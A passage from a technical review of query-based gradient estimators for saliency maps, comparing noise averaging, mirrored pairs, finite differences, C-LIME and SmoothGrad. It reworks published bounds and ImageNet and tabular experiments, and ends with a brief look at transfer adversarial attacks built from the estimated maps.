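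Mirrored pairs become useful when the score is curved. Near a peak, for example, the score falls whichever way the noise moves the image. Centring leaves this drop in every difference, where it multiplies the noise and adds to the error. In a mirrored pair, the drop is the same on both sides and cancels, as does every other part of the score that does not depend on the sign of the noise. Only the odd parts remain, which are the slope and the third-order term that causes the bias. Mirrored pairs therefore have the same expected value as the plain estimator, including its bias towards the smoothed gradient.

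Small noise also makes the effect of curvature negligible without requiring additional passes. Pairs are most useful when σ has to be fairly large, either because the scores are coarse or because the user wants a gradient smoothed over a wide neighbourhood.

### Changing one pixel at a time

An alternative is to take a finite difference for each input value. For a linear score, this gives the exact derivative whatever the step size, and the whole gradient takes d + 1 = 150,529 forward passes. With the same number of passes, the estimate from centred noise reaches a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true gradient, and it needs more than four times as many to reach 0.9.

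Finite differences can also work with fewer than 150,529 passes, so avoiding that many passes, the usual reason for choosing noise, doesn't rule them out. *Derivative-Free Optimization via Adaptive Sampling Strategies* (2024) describes a version that estimates the derivatives for a random subset of the features, sets the other derivatives to zero and scales up the result so that it is correct on average. If the subset contains m of the d pixels, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(m/d).

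Each centred copy gives one number, the slope of the score in the direction of its noise vector. With n copies, the user knows the slope in n random directions out of d = 150,528, and these contain, on average, a fraction n/d of the gradient's squared length. Without further assumptions about the gradient, the user cannot recover more from those n numbers, so the same formula, √(n/d), is a ceiling for any estimate that uses random directions.

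Averaging stays below the ceiling because random noise vectors overlap slightly and the average counts the overlap twice. We can correct for the overlap afterwards by solving a system of equations, or prevent it by choosing directions at right angles to each other. *A Structured Tour of Optimization with Finite Differences* (Rando, Molinari and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of choosing perpendicular directions with independent random directions. It found that the perpendicular directions gave much more accurate gradients and took about as much computation to generate.

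The table gives the approximate cosine for a linear score.

| Forward passes | Centred noise | Mirrored pairs | Directions at right angles, or a random subset of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.081 | 0.058 | 0.081 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 150,529 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

At 1,000 passes, centred noise is about as good as any alternative. High-dimensional noise vectors are nearly at right angles by chance, so there is little overlap to correct. *The Multi-Query Paradox in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a much larger problem, training a language model with 0.6 billion parameters from its outputs alone. With at most 100 queries per step, the method that corrects for overlap essentially reduces to a rescaled average.

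The subset of pixels has the same average cosine as centred noise but gives a different map. It gives exact derivatives for 1,000 pixels and leaves the rest blank. If a few hundred pixels hold most of the gradient, a random subset will probably miss nearly all of them, and the cosine will vary a lot from one draw to the next. Centred noise gives a faint, noisy version of the whole map, and its cosine is about the same however the gradient is distributed.

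### The bounds and experiments of Berahas and colleagues

Berahas and colleagues asked whether random directions have any advantage over finite differences for minimising a function without using its derivatives. They measured the relative error, which is the distance between the estimated and true gradients divided by the length of the true gradient. The theory behind their optimisation method requires this error to be below 1/2 with sufficiently high probability.

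For a linear function and centred Gaussian noise, they show that the squared relative error averages (d + 1)/n. Reducing it to 1/4 takes n = 4(d + 1) copies, or about 602,000 for the photograph. The cosine is then 0.89, so their criterion is nearly equivalent to the target of 0.9.

They also derived bounds that hold with a given probability. For a relative error of 1/2 with 90% probability on an image of this size, they proved that about 55 million copies are enough for general smooth functions and that at least 221,000 are necessary for linear functions. They considered the lower bound weak and checked it by simulation, using a linear function of 32 variables and 10,000 repetitions for each sample count. A single copy never brought the relative error below 1, and 128 copies, four per variable, brought it below 1/2 only about half the time. This matches the formula for the average error.

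Relative error is a stricter measure than an explanation needs, because it also counts errors in overall scale. At 10,000 copies, the centred estimate for the photograph has a relative error of about 3.9, while a blank map has an error of 1, even though the estimate has a cosine of 0.25 with the true gradient and the blank map contains no information. Shrinking the estimate by the right factor would bring its error just below 1. A user who needs only the pattern can therefore stop earlier than one who needs the size of the derivatives, although the number of copies needed still grows in proportion to d.

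The largest experiment used 5,330 points from 69 standard test functions. It included linear interpolation, which solves a system of equations to fit a linear function exactly through d randomly perturbed points. The table gives the share of points at which the relative error was below 1/2 when the functions were evaluated without error. The pass counts exclude the single evaluation at the unperturbed point.

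| Method | Passes | Step 10⁻⁸ | Step 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite differences, one-sided | d | 98.6% | 42.7% |
| Finite differences, two-sided | 2d | 98.6% | 93.4% |
| Linear interpolation | d | 98.2% | 27.6% |
| Centred Gaussian noise | d | 7.1% | 4.1% |
| Centred Gaussian noise | 8d | 86.9% | 45.8% |
| Mirrored Gaussian pairs | 8d | 51.2% | 48.1% |

With the tiny step, every function is practically linear, so half the passes in mirrored pairs are wasted. With the larger step, curvature matters, and mirrored pairs match centred noise on this count. Their typical error is then clearly lower, about 0.59 against 1.12 for centred noise. Two-sided finite differences do better still, with a quarter of the passes.

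Given the same d noise vectors and scores, interpolation becomes exact as the step shrinks, but the noise method does not. Its centred average equals the interpolated gradient multiplied by a matrix of the chance overlaps between noise vectors. This matrix equals the identity on average but not in any one draw, and a smaller step does not bring it closer.

For the photograph, however, interpolation would need a table of 22.7 billion numbers, or about 91 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the time to solve the equations grows with the cube of d. If the directions are at right angles to each other, there is no need to solve the equations.

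Berahas and colleagues concluded that random smoothing had no theoretical or practical advantage in their setting. However, they found that plain finite differences performed badly on some tasks in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). On those tasks too, random directions at right angles to each other worked better than Gaussian noise. The researchers suggested that randomness helps a search escape poor solutions, but this benefit does not carry over to a saliency map, which involves no search.

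### When random directions are better

Hikima and Takeda (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise*, reach the opposite conclusion under different assumptions. In one of their examples, a seller sets prices for many products and sees only the resulting sales, which vary at random. Each observation has a fresh error that averages zero and has no upper limit, whereas Berahas and colleagues assumed errors that may be systematic but never exceed a fixed size.

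Dividing by a small step magnifies random errors, so the user has to take a larger step, and curvature then causes bias. In Hikima and Takeda's bounds, stepping along random directions magnifies the observation error as much as stepping along single coordinates, given the same number of observations and the same step length. But the bound on the squared bias grows with d for single coordinates and not for directions drawn uniformly from a sphere.

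Random directions therefore allow a larger step. They add variance of their own, but it is negligible with the many samples that the observation error already requires. To reach a given accuracy in optimisation, the total number of observations grows with d² for random directions and d³ for coordinates. For smoother functions, it grows with d² for random directions and d^2.5 for coordinates. Simulations of pricing and of a classifier whose applicants adapt to it agreed with the theory.

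Most image classifiers always return the same score for the same image, so the assumptions of Berahas and colleagues are closer to the usual case. But noise has another advantage on images, even when the score is linear. A pixel can change by at most 1, and changing it by 0.1 in the running example moves the logit by only about 0.0026. If the service rounds to two decimal places, most one-pixel differences become zero. Noise of the same size on all the pixels moves the logit by about 1.

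Random error in the score widens the gap between finite differences and centred noise. Suppose the logit varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 between identical queries, and the user already knows the average score of the unchanged image. With steps of 0.1, finite differences need about 1,500 repeated readings per pixel, or about 227 million passes for the image, before the error in a typical derivative is as small as the derivative itself. Centred noise reaches the same relative error with about 152,000 passes. Even with a step of 1, the full range of a pixel, finite differences would need 2.3 million passes.

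The advantage comes from changing many pixels at once, not from the independence of the noise vectors. Orthogonal directions that spread over the whole image have the same advantage, without the overlap between noise vectors.

### Fewer copies by assuming structure

The ceiling of √(n/d) holds only without prior knowledge of the gradient. Luo, Barut and Jin (2021), in *Statistically Consistent Saliency Estimation*, assume that important pixels form connected regions, so that neighbouring pixels usually have the same derivative.

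Their target is the linear function that best fits the change in score over noisy copies. With independent Gaussian noise, its natural estimate is exactly the centred likelihood-ratio estimator. They note that its error shrinks very slowly, in proportion to √(p/n), where p is the number of pixel positions. They therefore add a second stage:

1. Average the products of centred score and noise over all the copies, as before.
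2. Consider every map that would explain these averages to within a set tolerance.
3. Choose the map with the smallest total variation, which is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels.

The last two steps form a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Solving it took under three seconds for a 28 by 28 map and requires no further queries to the model.

Luo and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants and logarithms, this takes s√p copies instead of p, where s is the number of neighbouring pairs whose derivatives differ. One colour channel of the photograph has p = 50,176 pixels, so √p = 224. If its gradient is constant inside a square of 20 by 20 pixels and zero elsewhere, then s = 80, the number of pairs across the border, and s√p is about 18,000.

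The saving disappears quickly as the map becomes more complicated. The two growth rates are equal at s = 224, the border length of a square with 56-pixel sides. A gradient that differs between all neighbours has s = 99,904, which makes the bound useless. The fluctuations that Smilkov and colleagues observed suggest that backpropagated gradients of deep networks tend to look like this. The assumption that s is small suits a heavily smoothed gradient better than the true one.

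Luo and colleagues also changed the noise. Independent noise is best for the plain estimate, but for the penalised estimate they propose correlated noise in which neighbouring pixels tend to move in opposite directions. This produces sharp contrasts in some places, which help the method find the borders of objects. They acknowledge that this also changes what the method estimates, since the target depends on the noise.

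They recommend σ around 0.02 and warn that with much smaller noise the predictions do not change and the map is close to zero. With exact scores, the map should be close to zero only where the gradient is, because dividing by σ² compensates for the smaller changes in the predictions. According to their own limit result, the target approaches the true gradient as the noise shrinks.

The method was tested on 500 ImageNet photographs with VGG-19, a deep network, using 6,000 forward passes per image. Each patch of 8 by 8 pixels was treated as a single feature, a strong assumption that leaves 784 positions. For a linear score and independent noise, the cosine formula gives 0.20 for 6,000 copies at full resolution. With patches it gives 0.94, or 0.85 if each patch has separate values for red, green and blue, but the map then has no detail within a patch.

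Methods were scored by the smallest share of the image that had to be masked, in order of importance, to change the predicted class. When masking shifted pixel values by 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, this share was 16.3% for the plain estimate, 17.0% for the penalised one and 26.9% for LIME. When masking used the image's mean colour, it was 11.8% for the plain estimate, 11.6% for the penalised one and 16.1% for LIME. KernelSHAP, a method related to LIME that divides credit using a rule from game theory, did best with mean-colour masking, at 7.4%.

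The two versions of Luo and colleagues' method differed by at most 0.7 percentage points under all four kinds of masking. The patches had already removed most of the variance, so the penalty made little difference.

### What absolute values do to the noise

Saliency maps usually show absolute values. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value among a pixel's three colours, and Luo and colleagues added all three. Taking absolute values discards the sign of each gradient and, if the gradients are estimated, also makes random error look like importance.

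At a pixel whose true derivative is zero, errors in the estimate average zero, but their absolute values average √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. With 1,000 centred copies in the running example, the standard deviation is 0.316, so an irrelevant pixel has an average brightness of 0.252. A pixel with a typical derivative of 0.026 averages 0.253, and one with ten times that averages 0.33. Adding the absolute values for the three colour channels raises the background to 0.76, and taking the largest of the three raises it to 0.42.

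The background is nearly the same everywhere, because the variance hardly depends on gᵢ, but it hides weak derivatives. A pixel's average estimate is proportional to its derivative, but after the absolute value is taken, the pixel's brightness above the background rises only with the square of the derivative, as long as the derivative is small compared with the error.

Averaging several estimated maps therefore lowers the background only if it is done before taking absolute values. The same is true of blurring a map over neighbouring pixels, provided that the derivatives at those pixels mostly have the same sign.

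Taking absolute values also inflates cosine similarity, because two maps with only positive entries point in broadly the same direction. If the true derivatives follow a bell curve, the absolute values of pure noise have a cosine of 2/π, or about 0.64, with those of the true gradient. At 1,000 centred copies, the cosine is 0.08 for the signed maps and still 0.64 for the absolute maps. At 100,000 copies, the cosines are 0.63 and 0.77.

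## Small tabular classifiers: estimates with and without access to gradients

Tabular data usually has tens of features, compared with 150,528 for the photograph, so a few hundred noisy copies can give a usable gradient. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, used tables to compare SmoothGrad, which needs backpropagated gradients, with a version of LIME that needs only class scores. They call this version C-LIME, for "Continuous LIME". It has four steps:

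1. Draw n noisy copies of the input, with Gaussian noise on every feature.
2. Query the classifier for the class score of each copy.
3. Fit a linear function to the scores by least squares, which means choosing the slopes and the intercept that minimise the average squared error.
4. Report the slopes as the explanation.

The standard LIME software sorts feature values into bins, gives distant samples less weight and can penalise complicated explanations. C-LIME does none of this. Agarwal and colleagues argue that it does not need to weight samples by distance, because its Gaussian samples already cluster around the input.

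### Three estimators with the same limit

Write a = x + z for a noisy copy and Σ for the covariance matrix of the noise. If the noise is independent and has the same scale σ on every feature, Σ is σ² times the identity matrix I. Agarwal and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad and C-LIME both converge, as n grows, to

Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

where cov(a, f(a)) lists the covariance of each feature with the class score. With independent noise, the entry for each feature is simply that covariance divided by σ².

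For SmoothGrad, the proof uses Stein's lemma, which holds for Gaussian noise:

cov(a, f(a)) = Σ E[∇f(a)]

With one feature, this is the integration by parts used for the lender's model. Multiplying both sides by Σ⁻¹ leaves the smoothed gradient, E[∇f(a)], on the right.

C-LIME fits an intercept b and slopes w by minimising E[(b + w·z − f(x + z))²]. Because the noise z has mean zero, setting the derivatives with respect to b and w to zero gives b = E[f(x + z)] and E[zzᵀ]w = E[z f(x + z)]. With a = x + z, E[zzᵀ] is Σ and E[z f(x + z)] is cov(a, f(a)), so w = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)).

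The likelihood-ratio estimator converges to the same limit. The score function of this noise is Σ⁻¹z, so the estimator averages f(x + z)Σ⁻¹z, whose expected value is Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)).

Agarwal and colleagues state their theorem for any function, but it fails for scores that jump. If a tree's score jumps from 0 to 1 exactly at the input, SmoothGrad returns 0 however many copies it uses, while C-LIME and the likelihood-ratio estimator converge to 0.40/σ.

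*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) describes SmoothGrad and C-LIME as two ways of fitting a linear function to the classifier over the same noisy copies of an input. C-LIME minimises the squared difference between the linear function's scores and the classifier's, and SmoothGrad minimises the squared difference between their gradients.

### How the estimators differ with a limited number of copies

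SmoothGrad averages gradients, while the likelihood-ratio estimator averages weighted scores. C-LIME starts from nearly the same weighted scores but multiplies them by the inverse of the sampled noise's covariance matrix, whereas the likelihood-ratio estimator uses the inverse of the known covariance matrix Σ. In any one sample, the noise on two features is correlated by chance, and C-LIME corrects for this.

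If the score is linear, SmoothGrad is exact with a single copy, because the gradient is the same everywhere. C-LIME is exact with d + 1 copies, because it fits d slopes and an intercept. The likelihood-ratio estimator still has random error, however many samples it uses.

A small amount of curvature shows what happens otherwise. Suppose that a classifier has 15 features and the logit

f(x) = 2 + x₁ + x₂x₃

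and that the input is x = 0. The true gradient is (1, 0, …, 0), and the smoothed gradient is the same at every noise scale because the third derivatives are zero. The only errors are therefore random. The table gives the typical length of the error with 1,000 copies, for a gradient of length 1.

| Noise variance σ² | SmoothGrad | C-LIME | Likelihood-ratio, centred | Likelihood-ratio, not centred |
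|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.13 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.044 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

SmoothGrad's gradient at a noisy copy is (1, z₃, z₂, 0, …, 0), so its squared error averages 2σ²/n. C-LIME fits the linear part exactly, but the remaining z₂z₃ term adds error to the slopes of all 15 features, for a squared error of about 19σ²/n. Both squared errors shrink in proportion to σ². The centred likelihood-ratio estimator has a squared error of (16 + 19σ²)/n, where the 16 comes from the linear part and does not shrink with σ. Without centring, the height of the score adds another 60/(σ²n).

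In this example, C-LIME needs 9.5 times as many copies as SmoothGrad to reach the same accuracy. For any quadratic score with d features, the factor is about d/2 + 2 when n is large. The gap widens with the number of features because a backpropagated gradient contains d numbers, while a class score is a single number. SmoothGrad can lose its advantage when the score rises steeply over a narrow range, as in the lender's model with wide noise.

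Berahas and colleagues saw the same difference in their tests on standard optimisation problems. As the step shrank, the estimate from fitting became nearly exact, but the one from averaging did not.

### The two sample bounds

Agarwal and colleagues also prove how many copies are enough to bring an estimate within a distance ε of its limit with probability at least 1 − δ. For SmoothGrad, this number is

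n ≥ C (∇f_max/ε)² ln(d/δ)

where ∇f_max is the greatest length of the gradient anywhere and C is an unspecified constant. For C-LIME, with scores between −1 and 1, it is

n ≥ C d ln(d/δ) / min(εσ², εσ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖, 1/σ²)²

The SmoothGrad bound does not depend on the noise scale σ. In the C-LIME bound, when the noise is small, the smallest term is εσ² or εσ³/‖x‖, and the required number of copies grows as 1/σ⁴ or 1/σ⁶. When the noise is very large, the smallest term is 1/σ², and the number of copies grows as σ⁴.

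If C and ∇f_max are 1, ε is 0.1, δ is 0.05, and the input has 15 features and length √15, the SmoothGrad bound is about 570 copies at any noise scale. With the same values, the C-LIME bound is about 130,000 copies for σ² = 1 and 130 billion for σ² = 0.01.

The proof of the SmoothGrad bound limits the error of each feature to ε/√d, but the inequality it uses would require d times as many copies as stated to guarantee this. The result still holds, because the mean squared error of SmoothGrad with n copies is at most ∇f_max²/n for any number of features d.

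The C-LIME bound depends on ‖x‖, although adding a constant to a feature does not change the slopes of a fit with an intercept. If every feature has been shifted to average zero, an applicant with average values has x = 0 and the bound is infinite, even though being average does not make the regression harder.

### Robustness to small changes in the input

Explanations are hard to trust if two nearly identical applicants get very different ones. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the smoothed gradient is Lipschitz continuous with constant ∇f_max/(2σ), so if two inputs are a distance r apart, their smoothed gradients differ by at most r∇f_max/(2σ). Doubling the noise scale σ halves this limit, which does not depend on the number of features.

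The constant is too small, however, because the proof omits a factor of two when it compares two probability distributions. The function f(x) = |x| is a counterexample. Its slope is −1 or 1, so ∇f_max = 1, and its smoothed gradient is 2Φ(x/σ) − 1. At x = 0 the smoothed gradient changes at a rate of 0.80/σ, which exceeds 0.5/σ.

The correct limit on how fast the smoothed gradient can change is √(2/π) ∇f_max/σ, or about 0.80 ∇f_max/σ. This follows from applying the likelihood-ratio formula to the gradient instead of the score. The smoothed gradient's rate of change in a given direction is the average of the gradient times the noise in that direction, divided by σ². The gradient's length is at most ∇f_max, and the noise in any one direction has an average absolute size of √(2/π)σ. *GREAT Score* (2023) uses the same factor, √(2/(πσ²)), in its limit on how fast a smoothed classifier's score can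 change. The correction raises the limit by 60% but leaves its dependence on σ unchanged.

### Experiments on three data sets

Agarwal and colleagues tested their results on small neural networks with two layers and ten units per hidden layer.

| Data set | Size | Features | Prediction | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1,000 points | 2 | Which of two clusters a point belongs to | 99.5% |
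| Polish bankruptcy | 10,503 companies | 15 | Whether the company will go bankrupt | 96.3% |
| Online shopping | 12,330 visits | 11 | Whether the visit ends in a purchase | 99.8% |

They removed the categorical features from the two real data sets and rescaled the rest to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For every test input, they computed both explanations with σ² = 1 and summed the absolute differences between them. The average difference fell as the number of copies rose, and they considered the methods equivalent on all three data sets with about 100 copies or more.

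This supports the theorem that the two methods share a limit, but it is not evidence that either comes close to the true gradient. With σ² = 1, the noise on each feature varies as much as the feature does across the whole data set. A noisy copy of a company is typically 3.9 units from the original, about as far as a typical company is from the average one. The explanation therefore describes the network's average slope over a wide region. The difference is also absolute, not relative, so it is small wherever both explanations are small, which can happen when probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

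Robustness was measured as the largest difference between the explanation of a test input and those of ten neighbours, made by adding noise with a variance of 0.01 to the input. This difference approached zero on all three data sets as the number of copies rose. SmoothGrad levelled off sooner than C-LIME, at about 200 copies, and closer to zero.

In the bankruptcy data, a neighbour is typically 0.39 units away. With σ = 1, the corrected limit on the change in the smoothed gradient is 0.31 ∇f_max. With σ = 0.1, the limit is 3.1 ∇f_max, which is uninformative because two smoothed gradients can never differ by more than 2 ∇f_max.

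### Why less noise led to faster convergence

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the bankruptcy experiment with σ² set to 0.01, 0.1 and 1. With less noise, SmoothGrad and C-LIME needed fewer copies to agree with each other and to become robust. Yet the C-LIME bound on the number of copies rises by a factor of a million as σ² falls from 1 to 0.01. The experiment does not contradict the bound, which only gives a sufficient number of copies, but the bound is no guide to choosing σ.

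They suspect that the mismatch comes from their worst-case treatment of the inverse covariance matrix. The example with 15 features suggests, more specifically, that the proof misses a cancellation. C-LIME is accurate because the chance errors in the noise covariance and in the weighted scores largely cancel, but the proof bounds the two errors separately and adds them. The resulting bound resembles the error of the uncentred likelihood-ratio estimator, which does grow as σ shrinks.

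The robustness result has a similar explanation. Averaging cannot make the gradient change faster, so if the true gradient varies slowly, the smoothed gradient does too, at any noise scale. The networks in these experiments use the smooth exponential linear unit activation, so their gradients have no jumps. The limit of 0.80 ∇f_max/σ matters more for networks with kinks, where the true gradient can change abruptly.

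For a smooth classifier with few features and precise scores, using small noise and a least-squares fit reduces both bias and variance. Random noise is hardly necessary in this case, because finite differences give nearly the true gradient of a 15-feature network with 16 queries.

### Choosing the neighbourhood

Han and colleagues proved that no linear explanation of a nonlinear classifier can be accurate in every neighbourhood. They tested this on networks that predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, and loan repayment from 24 features of an applicant. They changed the features that an explanation ranked lowest and measured how much the output changed, with a smaller change indicating a better explanation.

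When the test replaced features with zero, LIME and Integrated Gradients were among the best methods. When it added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. The ranking thus depended on whether the test changed the inputs the same way as the method did.

Ye (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, found that heavier smoothing made maps more stable, meaning less sensitive to which examples the network had been trained on, but also less faithful to the unsmoothed gradient. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) reports that some settings of SmoothGrad and LIME gave strictly worse explanations than others, so changing σ does not always trade one property for the other.

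Current practice is close to C-LIME but often keeps LIME's weights and penalty. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses 200 copies of each input with Gaussian noise added, weights them by their similarity to the input and fits a ridge regression, which penalises large slopes. Agarwal and colleagues show that with a penalty of strength λ on the squared slopes, the limit becomes (Σ + λI)⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)). With independent noise of variance σ², the penalty multiplies every slope by σ²/(σ² + λ). For σ² = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the slopes are about 9% of the smoothed gradient, but the ranking of the features does not change.

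The weights can leave most of the copies with almost no effect on the estimate. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) calculated that with LIME's default settings and an image of 20 superpixels, a copy with half of them removed gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. They proved that drawing copies close to the input gives the same limit as giving distant copies less weight. For Gaussian noise and a Gaussian weight, this means using a smaller σ.

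In tests on photographs, each method was run with ten random seeds, and the 20 highest-ranked superpixels were compared across runs. For LIME, the superpixels shared by two runs made up only about 40% of those selected by either, even with more than 2,000 samples. Two versions without weights, one of which used Gaussian noise, were stable with 200 to 400 samples.

For some uses, it makes little difference whether the slopes come from scores or from gradients. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) uses a local linear model to work out what rejected loan applicants could change to be accepted. Replacing LIME, which uses only scores, with SmoothGrad, which uses gradients, barely changed the "price of recourse", the paper's measure for comparing these recommendations.

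## ImageNet classifiers: the 2024 likelihood-ratio saliency experiments

Deep image classifiers compute scores that are far from linear in a photograph's 150,528 features. Zhang and colleagues tested the likelihood-ratio estimator on such networks, trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Their March 2024 preprint reports how well the resulting saliency maps did in deletion and insertion tests, and how closely the estimated gradients matched backpropagated ones.

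On 2 July 2024 the first author, Zeliang Zhang, withdrew the preprint, commenting that the evaluation relied on "small datasets and limited models", whose bias "leads to misleading conclusions". In the notice, he gave no corrected results and mentioned no mistake in the method. Under the preprint server's guidance, *Withdrawing an article*, earlier versions stay readable and authors should not withdraw a paper merely to update it. Readers can still check the formulas, but the measured scores are weak evidence.

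### The algorithm and its settings

The algorithm estimates the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the network's probability for the correct class. It has six steps:

1. Make n copies of the image.
2. Draw an independent Gaussian noise vector for each copy and add it.
3. Run every noisy copy through the network and compute its loss.
4. Multiply each noise vector by the loss of its copy.
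5. Average the products.
6. Pass the average to an existing saliency method in place of the backpropagated gradient.

The gradient of the loss is the gradient of ln p with the sign reversed, so when brightening a pixel raises the probability, it lowers the loss. A map of absolute values looks the same for both gradients. The algorithm omits the division by σ², which affects only the overall scale.

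It also omits centring. This can matter even when the image's own loss is small, because the variance depends on the losses of the noisy copies. An image with p = 0.95 has a loss of only 0.05, but a noisy copy has a loss of 6.9 if the noise is so strong that the network spreads its probability evenly over the 1,000 classes.

For each gradient, Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 copies and a grid of 3 × 3 blocks, adding noise with a variance of 1.0 to one block at a time. The relative strength of this noise depends on the pixel scale, which their list of settings omits. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the noise's standard deviation of 1 equals the entire range. ImageNet networks usually take standardised pixels with a range of about 4.4, which would make the standard deviation about 23% of the range. On a scale of 0 to 255, it would be 0.4%.

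The pixels were most likely standardised, in which case the noise is slightly above the 10% to 20% of the range that Smilkov and colleagues recommended for SmoothGrad. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which tests a newer explanation method against older ones, runs SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies of each image and noise of 10% or 15%.

### Four kinds of map

Zhang and colleagues made four kinds of map, each once with backpropagated gradients and once with estimated ones: the plain gradient at the image (the "vanilla" map), SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients with 50 points along its path, and a variance map. The variance map takes the variance of the SmoothGrad gradients at each pixel, so it highlights pixels whose derivatives change a lot from one noisy version of the image to the next.

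An estimated vanilla map takes 1,000 forward passes. Estimated Integrated Gradients needs a new estimate at each of the 50 points, so it takes 50,000 passes, or 50 seconds at 1,000 images a second.

Estimation also changes what the maps show, because an estimated vanilla map approximates a smoothed gradient, as SmoothGrad does. Using estimated gradients inside SmoothGrad therefore smooths the score twice. The variances of independent noise add, so if the noise covered the whole image, the result would be the smoothed gradient for a variance of 2.0. Estimating in blocks weakens the second smoothing, because it affects only one block at a time.

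The variance map has a different problem. Errors in the estimated gradients also vary from one noisy version to the next, so they add variance at every pixel, even those that have no effect on the loss.

### Deletion and insertion scores

The experiments used 1,000 random photographs from the ImageNet validation set that all four networks classified correctly. Three of the networks, ResNet-18, ResNeXt-50 and DenseNet-121, are convolutional, which means they build up their output from small local filters. The fourth, ViT-B, is a transformer that divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. RISE, the method based on random masks, used 8,000 passes per image.

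In the two tables below, each cell gives the score in percent with backpropagated gradients, followed by the score with estimated ones. RISE uses no gradients, so it has a single score.

Deletion scores (lower is better):

| Map | ResNet-18 | ResNeXt-50 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 15.7 / 15.4 | 16.9 / 16.2 | 14.8 / 14.5 | 18.3 / 18.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 13.9 / 12.4 | 15.4 / 14.8 | 14.4 / 14.0 | 17.4 / 16.6 |
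| Variance | 12.1 / 11.2 | 14.7 / 13.9 | 14.4 / 13.8 | 16.9 / 16.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.9 / 10.3 | 13.1 / 12.5 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 15.1 / 14.3 |
| RISE | 13.3 | 15.8 | 15.7 | 16.5 |

Insertion scores (higher is better):

| Map | ResNet-18 | ResNeXt-50 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 58.2 / 58.7 | 62.5 / 62.6 | 60.5 / 61.0 | 65.2 / 65.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 60.9 / 61.3 | 65.7 / 66.1 | 61.3 / 62.8 | 67.9 / 68.3 |
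| Variance | 61.3 / 61.9 | 66.4 / 67.4 | 61.9 / 63.2 | 67.4 / 69.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 62.2 / 64.8 | 68.5 / 69.5 | 65.2 / 66.5 | 70.0 / 72.5 |
| RISE | 60.3 | 63.1 | 62.9 | 67.3 |

The estimated version beats the backpropagated one in all 32 comparisons, by 0.9 points on average and by 1.5 points for Integrated Gradients. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the smoothing effect of the noise.

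If smoothing is the reason, it is fairer to compare the estimated vanilla map with backpropagated SmoothGrad, because both use noise with a variance of 1.0 and have nearly the same target. The estimated map is worse in all eight comparisons, by 1.4 points on average. The estimation error therefore probably lowers the scores, and comparing the two vanilla maps hides this.

Zhang and colleagues write that RISE trails the gradient methods by 0.85 points on average. In their table, the gap to the four backpropagated methods is 0.54 points, and RISE beats the vanilla gradient by 1.45 points. Among methods that only query the network, RISE beats the estimated vanilla map by 1.1 points and loses to estimated Integrated Gradients by 4.0. However, RISE used eight times as many passes as the vanilla map and less than a sixth as many as Integrated Gradients, so neither comparison is at equal compute.

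The tables give no margins of error. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) ran similar tests on ImageNet and found that insertion scores had a standard deviation of about 25 points across images. With that spread, an average over 1,000 images would have a standard error of 0.8 points, nearly as large as the typical advantage of the estimated maps. The uncertainty about that advantage is smaller, because both versions explain the same images. The 32 comparisons also share these images, so they are not independent.

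The methods also rank differently in the survey. Its ImageNet insertion scores were 0.50 for RISE, 0.34 for SmoothGrad and 0.27 for Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the order in the table above. On deletion, however, Integrated Gradients did better than RISE in both studies.

The tables also lack a row for pixels removed in random order, which would show how much of a score comes from the map. Cai and Wunder included one in a deletion test on Inception-v3, another ImageNet network. They measured the average relative drop in the class score, so higher was better. With 5,000 queries per image, the plain estimated gradient scored 0.38 when blurred values replaced the removed pixels and 0.73 when random values did. Removing pixels in random order scored 0.40 and 0.74. Backpropagated SmoothGrad did no better than random order with blurred values (0.38), but clearly better with random values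 (0.86).

### Using the maps to attack other networks

Zhang and colleagues also used the maps to make adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. They computed the changes on ResNet-101 and Inception-v3 and tested whether other networks also misclassified the altered images. No pixel could change by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, and each attack took ten steps.

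| Map | Average success, backpropagated | Average success, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 59.1% | 60.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Variance | 61.1% | 62.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 67.4% | 69.2% |

These figures are averages over the six networks in the results. RISE averaged only 24.6%. A RISE map shows which pixels are important but not whether to brighten or darken them, whereas a gradient shows both.

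The accuracy of the estimated gradients does not easily explain their success. Attacks of this kind usually move every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of its derivative. For a linear score with normally distributed derivatives and estimation errors, a step based on an estimate whose cosine similarity to the true gradient is c changes the score c times as much as a step based on the true gradient, so a cosine of 0.08 would give only 8% of the effect.

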